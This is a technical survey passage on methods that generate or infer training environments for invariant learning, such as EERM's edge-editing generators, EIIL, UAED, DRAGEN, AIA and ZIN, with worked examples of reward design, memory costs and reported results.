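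Plain gradient steps would make this learning very slow. A reward of 0.01 requires risks with a standard deviation of 0.1. At that reward and the published learning rate of 0.005, each draw of an edit raises its score by at most 0.00005. Doubling the edit's odds requires a rise of about 0.69, or nearly 14,000 draws, and at the start the generator draws any particular edit about once in 7,650 rounds. The initial reward is probably much lower than 0.01, since the effects of random edits largely cancel when averaged over thousands of nodes. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's steps, such as Adam, can move the scores much faster, and the plain update in the published algorithm may be a simplification. But if the generators do learn slowly, EERM in practice resembles training on several randomly edited graphs.

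The paper also describes the reward inconsistently. The appendix states that the reward "can be defined as the inverse loss", but the algorithm printed below uses the variance. If the inverse loss meant $1/L_k$ or $-L_k$ for the learner's loss on graph $k$, every generator would get a higher reward for making prediction easier. The risks would then tend to converge, which is the opposite of what the method needs. The algorithm matches the objective and the overview figure, which both specify the variance. The phrase "inverse loss" would also fit if "loss" meant the negative variance, which the generators minimise.

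### One round of training

In each round, every generator samples a graph. The learner makes predictions on all $K$ graphs, which gives $K$ risks. The variance of these risks is the reward for one REINFORCE update of every generator. The algorithm repeats these steps $T$ times with newly sampled graphs. After the last repetition, the learner takes one gradient step on the variance of the risks plus $\beta$ times their average.

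The learner's update uses the same graphs that produced the generators' last reward, so the generators' own update affects the learner only in the next round. It also treats the graphs as fixed, although in the bilevel problem the best generators depend on the learner. Whether these alternating updates converge is a separate question.

Each learner step requires predictions on $KT$ graphs and gradients through $K$ of them, whereas ordinary training uses one graph. With $K=5$ and $T=1$, each step takes about five times as much GNN computation.

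The first author released the code under the username qitianwu, in *GraphOOD-EERM*, together with commands for running the experiments on Cora and Amazon-Photo. These commands differ from the settings in the paper's appendix:

| Setting | Wu and colleagues, both datasets | qitianwu, Amazon-Photo | qitianwu, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators ($K$) | not stated | 5 | 10 |
| Edits sampled per node ($s$) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
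| Generator updates per learner update ($T$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the average risk ($\beta$) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Generators' learning rate | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Learner's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The difference in $s$ has the largest effect on what the generators can do. On Amazon-Photo, a generator can make up to 7,650 edits with the released command and up to 38,250 with the paper's setting. The released command's lower $\beta$ also puts more weight on robustness, but the model is trained against smaller changes to the graph.

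Wu and colleagues chose their settings by comparing results on validation data. They tried 1, 5 and 10 edits per node, five values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 3, and either one or five generator updates per learner update. For OGB-Arxiv, a much larger citation network, they used one edit per node and five generator updates.

### The memory cost of a score for every pair

The score matrix grows with the square of the number of nodes. At four bytes per entry, one matrix for Cora takes $2{,}703^2\times4$ bytes, or about 29 MB, so ten generators need about 290 MB. One matrix for Amazon-Photo takes 234 MB, so five generators need 1.2 GB. A matrix for all 169,343 papers in OGB-Arxiv would take about 115 GB, more than twice the memory of the largest graphics card that Wu and colleagues report using.

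Those figures cover only the scores. Because of the softmax, each draw also changes the scores of the edits that the generator did not select, so the gradient fills a matrix of the same size. The scores and gradients for five generators would fill a 48 GB card at about 35,000 nodes, before storing the GNN or the edited graphs. The matrix $B^k$ takes little memory, because it has at most $s$ ones in each row and a program can store just their positions.

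Wu and colleagues do not describe a sparse version of the scores, but their experiments do not need a matrix for all of OGB-Arxiv, because the generators run only during training and the training graph contains only papers published before 2011. Most experiments ran on cards with 11 GB of memory, and the more demanding ones used cards with 48 GB. Another large dataset, Elliptic, contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions, and a single matrix covering all of them would take about 166 GB. However, the dataset is divided into 49 separate snapshots averaging about 4,200 transactions each, and a matrix for a snapshot of that size takes only about 70 MB.

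Limiting the possible edits would reduce memory use much further. With 100 candidate edits per node in OGB-Arxiv, for instance, the scores would take 68 MB per generator. But choosing the candidates would add another assumption about how environments differ.

Each generator is also tied to one graph, because it holds a score for every pair of that graph's nodes. A training set with several graphs therefore needs a separate set of scores for each. The implementation in GOOD, a software library that adapts the original code, likewise creates its graph editor for a fixed number of nodes. The final model can still be used on new graphs because it makes predictions without the generators.

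### What the variance reward favours

The variance reward is highest when the risks split between two extremes. Suppose that the available edits can produce any risk between 0 and $M$ for the current learner. If all the risks but one are fixed, the variance is a quadratic function of the remaining risk, with a positive coefficient of $(K-1)/K^2$ on its square. A function of this shape has its maximum at one end of the range, so moving a risk from the middle to the better end always increases the reward. The best arrangement therefore has some number $q$ of the risks at $M$ and the rest at 0, which gives

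$$\mathrm{Var}=M^2\,\frac{q}{K}\left(1-\frac{q}{K}\right).$$

For an even number of generators, the variance of the risks is largest, at $M^2/4$, when half the risks are 0 and half are $M$. Five risks cannot split evenly, so their variance is largest, at $0.24M^2$, when two are at one end and three at the other. If the lowest achievable risk is above 0, the same results hold with $M$ as the difference between the highest and lowest achievable risks.

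The gradient of the reward pushes risks above the average up and risks below it down, because both changes increase the variance. With risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the average is 0.6, so the first two would tend to fall and the third to rise. The algorithm doesn't assign generators to the high or low end, but generators that start out alike can separate because of chance differences in their samples.

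Randomness in a single generator can also increase the reward. If each of five generators independently produced a risk of 0 or $M$ with equal probability, the expected variance would be $0.2M^2$. That is five sixths of the maximum, even though the generators would be identical. A fixed split gives a modestly higher reward.

Two generators can already achieve the maximum variance of $M^2/4$, so adding more does not raise it. Ten generators also reach this maximum if five produce the same easy graph and the other five the same hard graph. The reward encourages differences in risk, which need not come from different kinds of environment. Two equally hard graphs have the same effect on the variance whether they are hard for unrelated reasons or are copies of each other. Additional generators may still help by chance, for example because they start from different scores, but the objective does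 not reward exploration.

About half of the generators are rewarded for making the task easier. For a GNN that averages features over neighbours, an edge between nodes with the same label often helps, and an edge between nodes with different labels often hurts. The reward depends on the true labels, so the new edges in an easy graph can contain information about those labels. A hard graph can have misleading edges in the same places. A learner that depends heavily on neighbours' features would do well on the easy graph and badly on the hard one, a difference that the variance penalty discourages.

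The size of the gap between risks affects how much weight each graph has in the learner's gradient. Suppose there are five generators, three whose graphs have risk 0 and two whose graphs have risk $M$, and $\beta=1$. If $M=1$, each easy graph has a weight of 0.04 and each hard graph a weight of 0.44, so the learner trains mostly on the hard graphs. If $M=2$, the weights are −0.12 and 0.68. The easy graphs' weight becomes negative once $M$ exceeds 1.25, so by creating a large gap, the generators can cause the learner to perform worse on the easy graphs.

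### Rewarding the spread or the worst case

An alternative is to reward each generator with the risk in its own graph, as in worst-case training. Every generator would then make its graph as hard as possible, and all the risks would reach $M$, so their variance would be zero. In EERM's objective, each graph would have the same weight, $\beta/K$, and the learner would minimise its average loss on the hardest graphs. Several generators would have no advantage over one, except that they might find different graphs with the same risk.

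The same collapse can occur if the generators maximise the learner's whole objective instead of just the variance. With a fraction $p$ of the risks at $M$ and the rest at 0, that objective equals

$$M^2p(1-p)+\beta Mp.$$

If we ignore the restriction to whole numbers of generators, this objective is largest at $p=(M+\beta)/(2M)$ when $\beta$ is smaller than $M$. When $\beta$ is at least $M$, it is largest at $p=1, where every risk is at the top. For $M=1$ and $\beta=1$, sending all five risks to the top gives an objective of 1, while sending three gives 0.84. So at the settings that Wu and colleagues used, leaving the average risk out of the generators' reward keeps the risks apart. It also means that the game is not zero-sum, since the learner tries to reduce the average risk but the generators are not rewarded for raising it.

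Worst-case training can leave risks unequal when the environments are fixed. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proposed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), minimises the highest risk over groups that the researcher defines in advance. Its adversary can only change the groups' weights, which are never negative. If the risks in three groups are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the adversary maximises the weighted risk by putting all the weight on the third group. It cannot make the first two groups harder, and the differences between groups remain. A generator with a worst-case reward has far more freedom because it creates the data on which the learner fails.

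A worst-case reward and a variance reward are both sufficient if the perturbation set, which contains all the environments that the generators can produce, includes ones where the spurious feature fails badly. In the Colored MNIST task, for example, a rule based on shape always has an error of 25%. Suppose that five generators can change the colours so that a rule based on colour is wrong anywhere between 10% and 90% of the time. Under a worst-case reward, the colour rule has an error of 90% in every generated environment, so training favours shape. Under a variance reward, the colour rule might have an error of 10% in three environments and 90% in the other two. Its average error is then 42% and the variance is 0.15, both higher than for the shape rule, so training again favours shape.

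The outcome changes if the generators can vary the colour rule's error only between 10% and 20%. Worst-case training then chooses colour, as it does with the task's two original training environments. The generators, rewarded for variance, still split the environments between 10% and 20%. With two of the five environments at 20%, the variance is 0.0024 and the average error is 14%. EERM's objective is $0.0024+0.14\beta$ for colour and $0.25\beta$ for shape, so it favours shape only if $\beta$ is below about 0.02. The variance penalty can therefore extrapolate beyond the perturbation set in this case, but only with a very small $\beta$. The paper uses values between 0.5 and 3, although it applies them to a training loss, not an error rate.

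A worst-case reward therefore suits problems where the generator's edits are realistic and the aim is to limit the damage they can do. For instance, someone trying to evade a fraud detector might add or remove a few edges, and it would be reasonable to train for the most harmful choice. Wu and colleagues took the idea of editing edges from research on such attacks. The reward is less suitable when the generator can produce graphs that would never occur, because the learner then prepares for the most damaging of them at the expense of realistic cases.

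A variance reward is more useful when the generated changes are milder than those expected in deployment and the goal is to detect reliance on a feature. Detecting that reliance requires giving the learner environments where the feature helps as well as ones where it hurts. The weakness of a variance reward is again unequal noise. If the best possible model has a risk of 0.1 on one graph and 0.7 on another, an even split between those graphs gives a variance of 0.09 without any spurious feature. A worst-case reward has a similar problem, because it favours the second graph even though no model could do better there. Regret, which some methods for training agents use as the reward, avoids this by subtracting the part of the risk that no model could remove.

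## Other ways to generate environments from existing data

EERM's generators edit a graph's edges to increase the variance of the risks. Generators for other kinds of data change different things and keep different things fixed. Most also have a different reward, usually a high loss or cost.

### Bounded changes to images

An adversary can alter the training images directly. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, did this for training data from a single source. For an image $x$ with label $y$, their adversary seeks an altered image $x'$ that maximises

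$$\ell(x',y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the learner's loss and $g$ is the output of its last hidden layer. The first term rewards a high loss, and the second penalises distance from the original image. Volpi and colleagues measure distance in these learned features because colouring a grey digit changes most of its pixels but not its meaning. The altered image keeps the original label, whether or not it still shows the same digit.

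The network first trains for 100 steps. The adversary then alters a sample of the images by 15 steps of gradient ascent, and the results join the training set. This cycle repeats $K$ times. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds altered, so the changes can accumulate.

The coefficient $\gamma$ limits the size of each change. Suppose that $g$ is a single score, and that a higher score means more confidence in the correct label. An image with a score of 0 has a logistic loss of 0.69. With $\gamma=10$, the adversary's best change lowers the score by 0.05 and raises the loss to 0.72. With $\gamma=1$, it lowers the score by 0.66 and raises the loss to 1.08. If the image starts with a score of 3, the score falls by only 0.05 even with $\gamma=1$, because the loss is nearly flat there. The adversary therefore makes its largest changes to images on which the network already has a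 high loss.

Volpi and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and tested it on four other digit datasets. The table compares ERM with the setting that did best on SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. That setting used four rounds and $\gamma=0.01$.

| Test set | ERM | Adversarial augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.3% | 34.6% |
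| MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8% | 59.8% |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | 40.6% | 45.0% |
| USPS (handwritten digits from post) | 78.9% | 77.5% |

With four rounds, all eleven values of $\gamma$ that Volpi and colleagues tried raised accuracy on the first three test sets and lowered it on USPS. They attribute the drop to the similarity between USPS and MNIST, since the adversary moves the training data away from the region where both datasets lie.

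The values of $\gamma$ ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, but accuracy on SVHN was 32.8% at one end and 34.0% at the other. In theory, a $\gamma$ of $10^4$ allows almost no movement in feature space. The penalty therefore probably did little to limit the size of the changes in these tests, and the fixed number of ascent steps may have mattered more.

The benefit also depended on the training source. In a second experiment, networks assigned a category to each pixel of simulated street scenes and were scored on the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Adversarial augmentation raised the score of a network trained on highway scenes at night from 13.2% to 22.9% when it was tested on spring scenes from a New York-like city. But when training used those spring scenes instead, adversarial augmentation did worse than ERM in nine of the ten test settings.

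When distance is measured in the learner's own features, the penalty discourages changes to a spurious feature the learner relies on, even though those changes would expose the shortcut. For example, if an X-ray classifier depends on laterality markers, swapping a marker moves the image far in feature space and so incurs a large penalty.

Later methods train a network to transform the images. *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (2021) uses a module that changes an image's style. Training alternates between two steps. The first makes the generated images differ from their sources by lowering an upper bound on the mutual information between them. The second raises the mutual information between images of the same class, which helps the classifier learn what they share across styles. With a single training source, the paper's largest reported gain over earlier methods is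 25.14%.

This reward increases with difference from the source, whether or not the difference raises the learner's loss. Maximising it without limit would remove the object as well as the style, so the module has to be designed to preserve the content. According to the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021), networks that translate whole images also take a lot of computation to train, which has led other researchers to alter the learner's internal features instead.

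### Splitting real data into environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes EIIL, a method that only regroups real examples and so cannot create an unrealistic image. EIIL first trains a reference model by ERM and freezes it. It then gives each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent to maximise the reference model's IRMv1 penalty, which depends on how much rescaling the model's output would change the risk. An invariant-learning method then trains a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments. Like the reward in EERM, the objective for the split leaves out the average risk.

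In Colored MNIST, the colour rule is wrong for 15% of the training images overall. If the reference model uses only colour, the ideal split puts every image where colour gives the right label in one environment and the rest in the other. The colour rule's error is then 0% in one environment and 100% in the other, while the shape rule's error is still 25% in both. Regrouping the images, without altering them, makes the colour rule's error differ far more between environments than it did originally.

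Some other splits would also break the colour rule but would be useless. For example, if all images labelled "low" went into one environment and all those labelled "high" into the other, no informative feature could have the same relation to the label in both. Using the IRMv1 penalty to choose the split avoids this. More confident predictions reduce the loss on images where colour predicts the label correctly and increase it on images where colour is wrong. In an environment with a single label, these two effects cancel for a well-calibrated colour model, so the penalty is zero.

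On Colored MNIST, test accuracy was 13.8% with ERM, 65.5% with IRM on the original environments and 68.4% with IRM on the inferred ones. The difference between the two IRM results is about as large as the variation between runs. The result was stronger on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds are pasted onto water backgrounds and most landbirds onto land. EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. A method that knew the true groups reached 84.6% on the worst group. Creager and colleagues reused settings that earlier researchers had tuned on validation data, and they describe the results as an optimistic view of what invariant learning can do.

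EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Suppose label noise in Colored MNIST is only 5%, so the shape rule is wrong 5% of the time and the colour rule is still wrong 15% of the time. ERM then favours shape. Splitting the data by the shape rule's mistakes gives that rule error rates of 0% and 100% in the two environments, while the colour rule is wrong 15% of the time in both, so colour looks invariant and the second stage selects it. When Creager and colleagues varied the label noise, EIIL failed below 10%, where ERM did well. On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one, probably because networks learn background colour early.

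Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the split and the learner, as EERM does with its generators and learner, but found no benefit. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates the two updates, so that each new split uses the learner's current features. Inferring environments has been less reliable on graphs. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* tested two such methods, MoleOOD and GIL, and both did worse than ERM.

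### Learning which transformations to use

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) introduces UAED, a method for cases where a researcher can name the kinds of change that matter. The researcher supplies a family of transformations, such as rotating images or changing how often their colours match their labels. UAED learns a probability distribution over the settings of these transformations, and the learner trains on environments drawn from that distribution.

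UAED's objective is the sum of the average risk, a penalty such as IRMv1 or the variance of the risks, and a second penalty for moving the distribution over environments away from a fixed starting point. The learner and the distribution both minimise this objective, which favours environments where the learner does well. The distribution is therefore not an adversary, although Matymov and colleagues describe it as testing the learner on worst cases late in training. A distribution concentrated on one environment would also have zero variance, so the second penalty is what keeps the environments diverse.

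The Colored MNIST results fit this reading. With the IRMv1 penalty, UAED had a worst-case accuracy of 72.3%, against 66.8% for IRM on the usual two environments. The colour rule was wrong 35% of the time on average in the environments UAED chose. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting point, this average fell to 20% and worst-case accuracy to 67.5%.

The improvement may also have a simpler explanation. The colour rule is wrong 35% of the time on average and the shape rule only 25%, so shape is the better predictor in that data and even ERM would favour it. The researchers had in effect identified colour as the spurious feature themselves when they made its reliability adjustable. IRM reached 72.2% accuracy when they set the colour rule's error rates by hand to 20% and 80%.

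The gain was larger on rotated digits, where worst-case accuracy rose from 65.8% to 94.2%. However, IRM trained on only two of the five test angles, while UAED learned to use all five about equally often. The comparison is therefore better evidence that having the right transformations helps than that UAED can handle unfamiliar ones.

### Searching a generative model

For some environments, it is hard to list the relevant transformations in advance. A robot that grasps objects, for example, may encounter mugs with narrower openings or bottles with odd necks. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) introduces DRAGEN, a method that uses a generative model to learn such variations from examples. DRAGEN trains an autoencoder, which compresses each environment into a short list of numbers, a point in the latent space, and reconstructs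 the environment from it. Small moves in the latent space tend to produce plausible variants, whereas small changes to pixels or to an object's surface often produce noise.

The adversary needs gradients of the robot's cost to make the task harder, but the simulator that measures this cost does not provide them. DRAGEN therefore trains a second network to predict the cost from the latent variables. Gradient ascent on these variables raises the predicted cost, minus a penalty for distance from the starting point, until it has risen by a chosen amount. The decoder turns the result into a new environment, which joins the training set. The robot's control policy trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats for 30 rounds, with the autoencoder and cost predictor updated each time.

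DRAGEN also limits how steeply the predicted cost can change across the latent space (a Lipschitz constraint). Ren and Majumdar aimed for a limit of 0.04, at which raising the predicted cost by 0.01 requires a move of at least 0.25. The constraint prevents the adversary from reaching its target through a tiny move that exploits a steep error in the predictor.

They tested the parts of the method on a pendulum that uses a camera to swing itself upright. The camera faces an image of a digit, which is the environment. They trained a separate policy for each of seven digits on MNIST images and tested it on USPS images. The table gives the normalised test reward.

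| Method | Digit 6 | Average over seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 0.842 | 0.727 |
| Without the Lipschitz constraint | 0.789 | 0.662 |
| Without the cost predictor (random latent moves) | 0.755 | 0.681 |
| Structured image noise (Perlin noise) | 0.750 | 0.683 |
| No generated environments | 0.733 | 0.666 |

On average, random moves in the latent space worked about as well as structured image noise. Without the Lipschitz constraint, the adversarial search was no better than generating no environments. DRAGEN's advantage in this test therefore depended on both the adversarial search and the constraint.

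Three grasping policies trained with DRAGEN in simulation picked up 39, 39 and 38 of 40 household objects with a real robot arm. Policies trained on the original objects alone picked up 34, 34 and 33, and policies trained on objects assembled from random shapes picked up 36 each time. The search needed graded scores to work. When Ren and Majumdar scored each simulated grasp only as a success or a failure, the generated objects showed little useful variety, so they instead scored each object by the lowest friction at which the robot could lift it.

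### Protecting features from the adversary

An adversary with a loss-based reward benefits from destroying the features that determine the label. *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Sui, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method intended to prevent this in graph classification, where each graph has one label. In a molecule, for instance, a functional group may determine a chemical property while the scaffold, such as a carbon ring, has little to do with it. The method, adversarial invariant augmentation (AIA), is meant to alter the scaffold and preserve the functional group.

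AIA uses two networks, each of which gives every node and edge a weight between 0 and 1. The adversary's weights aim to raise the classifier's loss, minus a penalty on distance in feature space similar to the one that Volpi and colleagues used. The other network's weights identify the features it judges stable. If these weights are $M_{\text{adv}}$ and $M_{\text{sta}}$, the weight in the final graph is

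$$(1-M_{\text{sta}})M_{\text{adv}}+M_{\text{sta}}.$$

Suppose the adversary gives an edge a weight of 0.1. If the stability weight is 0.9, the final weight is 0.91, so the edge keeps almost all of its weight. If the stability weight is 0.1, the final weight is 0.19. The final weight is never below the stability weight.

The protection depends on correctly identifying which features are stable. The network that identifies them learns by reducing the classification loss on the training data. If a certain scaffold usually accompanies the label there, marking it as stable reduces the loss, and the adversary can then no longer weaken the scaffold. Marking the whole graph as stable would stop the adversary completely, so the method also needs to limit how much it protects.

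Sui and colleagues report that AIA outperforms earlier methods when test graphs contain unfamiliar features. But AIA only reduces the weights of existing nodes and edges, so it cannot build a new scaffold. Their formal measure of novelty does not reflect this limitation, because it counts the probability that falls on graphs found in only one of the two distributions, regardless of how different the graphs are. Reducing every edge weight from 1 to 0.99 would produce graphs that never occur in the training data and so get the maximum score.

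### How large the perturbation set should be

The table compares the designs and gives an example of a shift that each one cannot produce.

| Design | What it changes | What it holds fixed | What drives it | Shift outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EERM (Wu and colleagues) | Edges | Node features and labels | Variance of the risks | New node features |
| Adversarial augmentation (Volpi and colleagues) | Pixels | Labels, and learned features approximately | High loss, small feature distance | Large changes in learned features |
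| EIIL (Creager and colleagues) | Grouping of examples | Inputs and labels | Violation of invariance by a reference model | Backgrounds absent from the data |
| UAED (Matymov and colleagues) | Frequency of each transformation | The list of transformations | Low risk and penalty, closeness to a starting distribution | Changes missing from the list |
| DRAGEN (Ren and Majumdar) | Latent variables | The robot's task | High predicted cost, small latent distance | Variations the autoencoder has not learned |
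| AIA (Sui and colleagues) | Weights of nodes and edges | Labels and features judged stable | High loss, small feature distance | New nodes or edges |

A tightly constrained generator cannot imitate many real shifts. Loosening the constraints lets it imitate more of them, but it can then also produce examples with wrong labels. EIIL uses only real examples, so it avoids this problem but gives the learner no new ones.

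Wrong labels can make an invariant feature look spurious. Suppose a generator for Colored MNIST can vary the colour rule's error between 10% and 20%, and can also redraw some low digits as high ones and some high digits as low ones without changing their labels. If it redraws a fraction $q$ of the digits in an environment, the shape rule's error rises from 0.25 to $0.25+0.5q$. With $q=0.3$ in one environment and $q=0$ in another, the shape rule's errors are 40% and 25%. This gap is 15 percentage points, while the colour rule's errors differ by at most 10, so a variance penalty penalises the shape rule more than the colour rule. This happens whenever the generator can redraw more than a fifth of the digits.

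Ren and Majumdar measured the effect of size by varying how far DRAGEN raised the predicted cost, as a share of the range of predicted costs. On digit 6, the test reward was 0.733 with no generated environments, 0.785 with a rise of 5%, 0.842 with 20%, 0.654 with 40% and 0.514 with 50%. The two largest rises therefore gave worse results than generating no environments. Ren and Majumdar attribute this decline to environments so difficult that training became unstable. Wrong labels cannot explain it, because the simulator measures the robot's actual performance in every generated environment. They found the best size for this digit by testing on images from the new source, which are usually unavailable during training.

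## When generated environments can and cannot reveal invariant features

EERM's generators can expose a spurious feature only if the virtual environments keep the labels correct and change that feature's relation to the label. When there are several spurious features, the environments must also vary in enough independent ways, because a combination of features can look stable even if no single one is. A high variance of risks does not guarantee that the environments meet any of these conditions.

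### Keeping the labels correct

Suppose that a node's label is the average of a causal feature over its neighbours, much as in the two-feature example from Wu and colleagues. Four neighbours have the value 1, so the label is 1. A generator then adds a fifth neighbour with the value −4 but keeps the label. The average is now 0, and in a real environment the label would be 0 too. The ideal predictor, which computes the average, has no error on the original graph but a squared error of 1 on the edited one. If the label contained random noise, the edit would still raise the expected squared error by 1.

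Equalising the risks now penalises the correct model. Suppose the learner predicts $\theta$ times the average, and one virtual graph has the original neighbours while another has the edited ones. The learner's risks are then $(1-\theta)^2$ and 1. They are equal at $\theta=0$, where the learner ignores the causal feature, and at $\theta=2$, where it gives the feature twice the correct weight. When both terms of EERM's objective are included, the correct value $\theta=1$ is best only if $\beta$ is at least 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the best values are 0.29 and 1.71. Doubling all the feature values raises the threshold for $\beta$ to 4, so the published setting of 2 would be too low.

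The damage is smaller in a large neighbourhood. Nodes in Amazon-Photo have about 31 neighbours on average. If all 31 have the value 1, adding one neighbour with the value −4 raises the squared error by only 0.02, while adding five raises it by 0.48.

Editing edges can also make labels wrong if the edges help to cause the labels, as in the neighbourhood example. An extra citation leaves a paper's subject label correct, because the subject depends on the paper's content. Wu and colleagues' tests on Cora and Amazon-Photo resemble the neighbourhood example, because a randomly initialised GNN generated the labels from the node features. EERM still did better than ERM in those tests, so some wrong labels need not cancel the method's benefit.

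### Changing the relation between feature and label

EERM's theory assumes that the relation between the non-invariant part of the input and the label changes arbitrarily across environments. The generators cannot change how a node's own features relate to its label, because they edit only edges and leave every node's features and label fixed. Suppose that each node has a colour, which matches the label for 90% of the nodes in the training graph. The colour still matches for 90% of the nodes in every virtual graph, although it might match for only 10% in a new environment.

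Some GNNs can weight a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. Such a network could predict from the node's own colour alone, with an error of 10% in every virtual graph, so its error would have no variance. The error of a rule that uses an invariant feature of the neighbours would vary with the edits. If that rule's average error is above 10%, the colour rule has both the lower average and the lower variance, so it scores better on EERM's objective for every $\beta$. The theorem that links invariance to the lowest worst-case risk does not apply here, because the virtual graphs do not meet an assumption it relies on.

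Edge edits change the relation between a node's label and its neighbours' features. They can therefore reveal when a network relies on its neighbours' colours, but they also disturb predictions that rightly depend on neighbours. In effect, EERM treats a node's own features as reliable and its neighbours' features as unreliable. This suits problems in which links differ between environments while the meaning of each feature stays the same, but not problems in which the features themselves shift.

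*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* gives a more general version of the requirement, called variation sufficiency. Every spurious part of the input must differ in its relation to the label between at least two training environments, while the invariant part's relation stays the same. If a spurious part has the same relation to the label in all of them, no algorithm can tell it from an invariant one, even with environment labels.

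Generating more data can also make the problem worse. The same paper considers graphs made of two pieces, one invariant and one spurious. The invariant piece disagrees with the label 25% of the time. The spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in another (15% in the pooled data). Two earlier methods, DIR and GREA, create new graphs by joining the piece they have identified as invariant in one graph to the remaining piece of another, and they give the result the first graph's label.

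The learner may identify the spurious piece as invariant because that piece predicts the label better in the pooled data. If it does, recombination keeps the spurious piece together with its label and replaces the invariant piece with one from a random graph. In the new data, the spurious piece still disagrees with the label 15% of the time, but the invariant piece disagrees 50% of the time and so carries no information about the label, which means that training on the generated graphs reinforces the original mistake.

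The paper says this failure extends to adversarial augmentation and cites EERM, but the proposition covers only recombination. EERM's generators do not estimate which part of the graph is invariant, so they cannot fail in exactly this way. They can still break the relation between an invariant feature and the label, as the example with the fifth neighbour shows.

### Why the observed data cannot decide

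Lin and colleagues illustrate their impossibility result for pooled data with a small example. A dataset has two binary features. The first, $X_1$, agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the second, $X_2$, agrees 85% of the time. At least two processes could have produced these data:

- $X_1$ is invariant and agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
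- $X_2$ is invariant and agrees with the label 85% of the time everywhere. $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

When their environments are pooled in equal parts, both processes give the same probability for every combination of $X_1$, $X_2$ and the label, so any algorithm must fail on at least one. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that any such pooled distribution can also be generated by another process with different invariant features.

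They tested this with Colored MNIST, which matches the first process if $X_1$ is the digit's shape and $X_2$ its colour, and with a new version that matches the second. In each dataset's test environment, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
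| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL treated the stronger feature as spurious in both datasets, but it was spurious only in the first. Only IRM, which was given the true environments, did well on both.

EERM has the same limit. The missing assumption comes from its choice to edit edges, so it treats a feature as invariant if the feature stays useful when the edges change.

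### Using information about where the data came from

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as its time or location. A function of $Z$ assigns each example, possibly in fractions, to $K$ environments. The learner has a shared classifier $f$, and for each environment ZIN also fits a separate classifier $f_k$ that uses the same features. The learner minimises

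$$R(f)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(f)-R_k(f_k)\big],$$

where $R_k$ is the part of the loss that comes from environment $k$. The brackets contain the loss that a separate classifier would avoid. An adversary chooses the assignment that makes this penalty as large as possible. Unlike the variance penalty, it does not punish the learner for noise that no classifier could remove, because the noise raises both terms in the bracket.

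Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to find the invariant features, under some technical assumptions and for a learner that selects from a list of separate features. The first is that $Z$ gives no information about the label beyond what the invariant features give. The second is that, for each spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ changes the feature's relation to the label. They also prove that ZIN fails if either condition does not hold. There is no such guarantee for networks that learn their own features from raw inputs.

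In one simulation, a spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the data and 70% in the second, while an invariant feature agreed 90% of the time throughout. ZIN, using time as $Z$, was 85.4% accurate in the worst of four test environments. IRM, given the true halves as environments, was 85.5% accurate, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

The results on real data show the effect of each condition. In photographs of celebrities in which smiling was correlated with gender, ZIN could use other annotations, such as age or glasses, but not gender. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, so a richer $Z$ separated the environments better. In classifying land cover outside the training regions, ZIN had an accuracy of 66.1% with location as $Z$ but only 62.5% with climate.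 Climate helps to predict land cover directly, which violates the requirement that $Z$ add no information about the label.

That requirement also rules out splits by label, which would penalise even an invariant feature. Lin and colleagues show that the condition fails if an adversary can assign each example to an environment independently, as in EIIL.

EERM's adversary has similar freedom. The result does not apply directly, because this adversary edits the data instead of splitting them. However, the edges it adds can carry information about the labels, which is the problem the condition is meant to exclude.

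For citation networks, the publication year could serve as $Z$. OGB-Arxiv provides the years, but EERM does not use them within its training data. The year would be suitable only if it did not help predict a paper's subject area once the invariant features were known. This condition could fail when a new field grows rapidly.

### Assuming which feature is stronger

The paper on environment augmentation tries to do without auxiliary information. Besides variation sufficiency, it assumes variation consistency, which means that the spurious part is either more strongly associated with the label than the invariant part in every training environment, or less strongly associated in every one. As written, the formal condition requires only that the two strengths differ in every environment, but the paper's explanation makes clear that their order should also stay the same.

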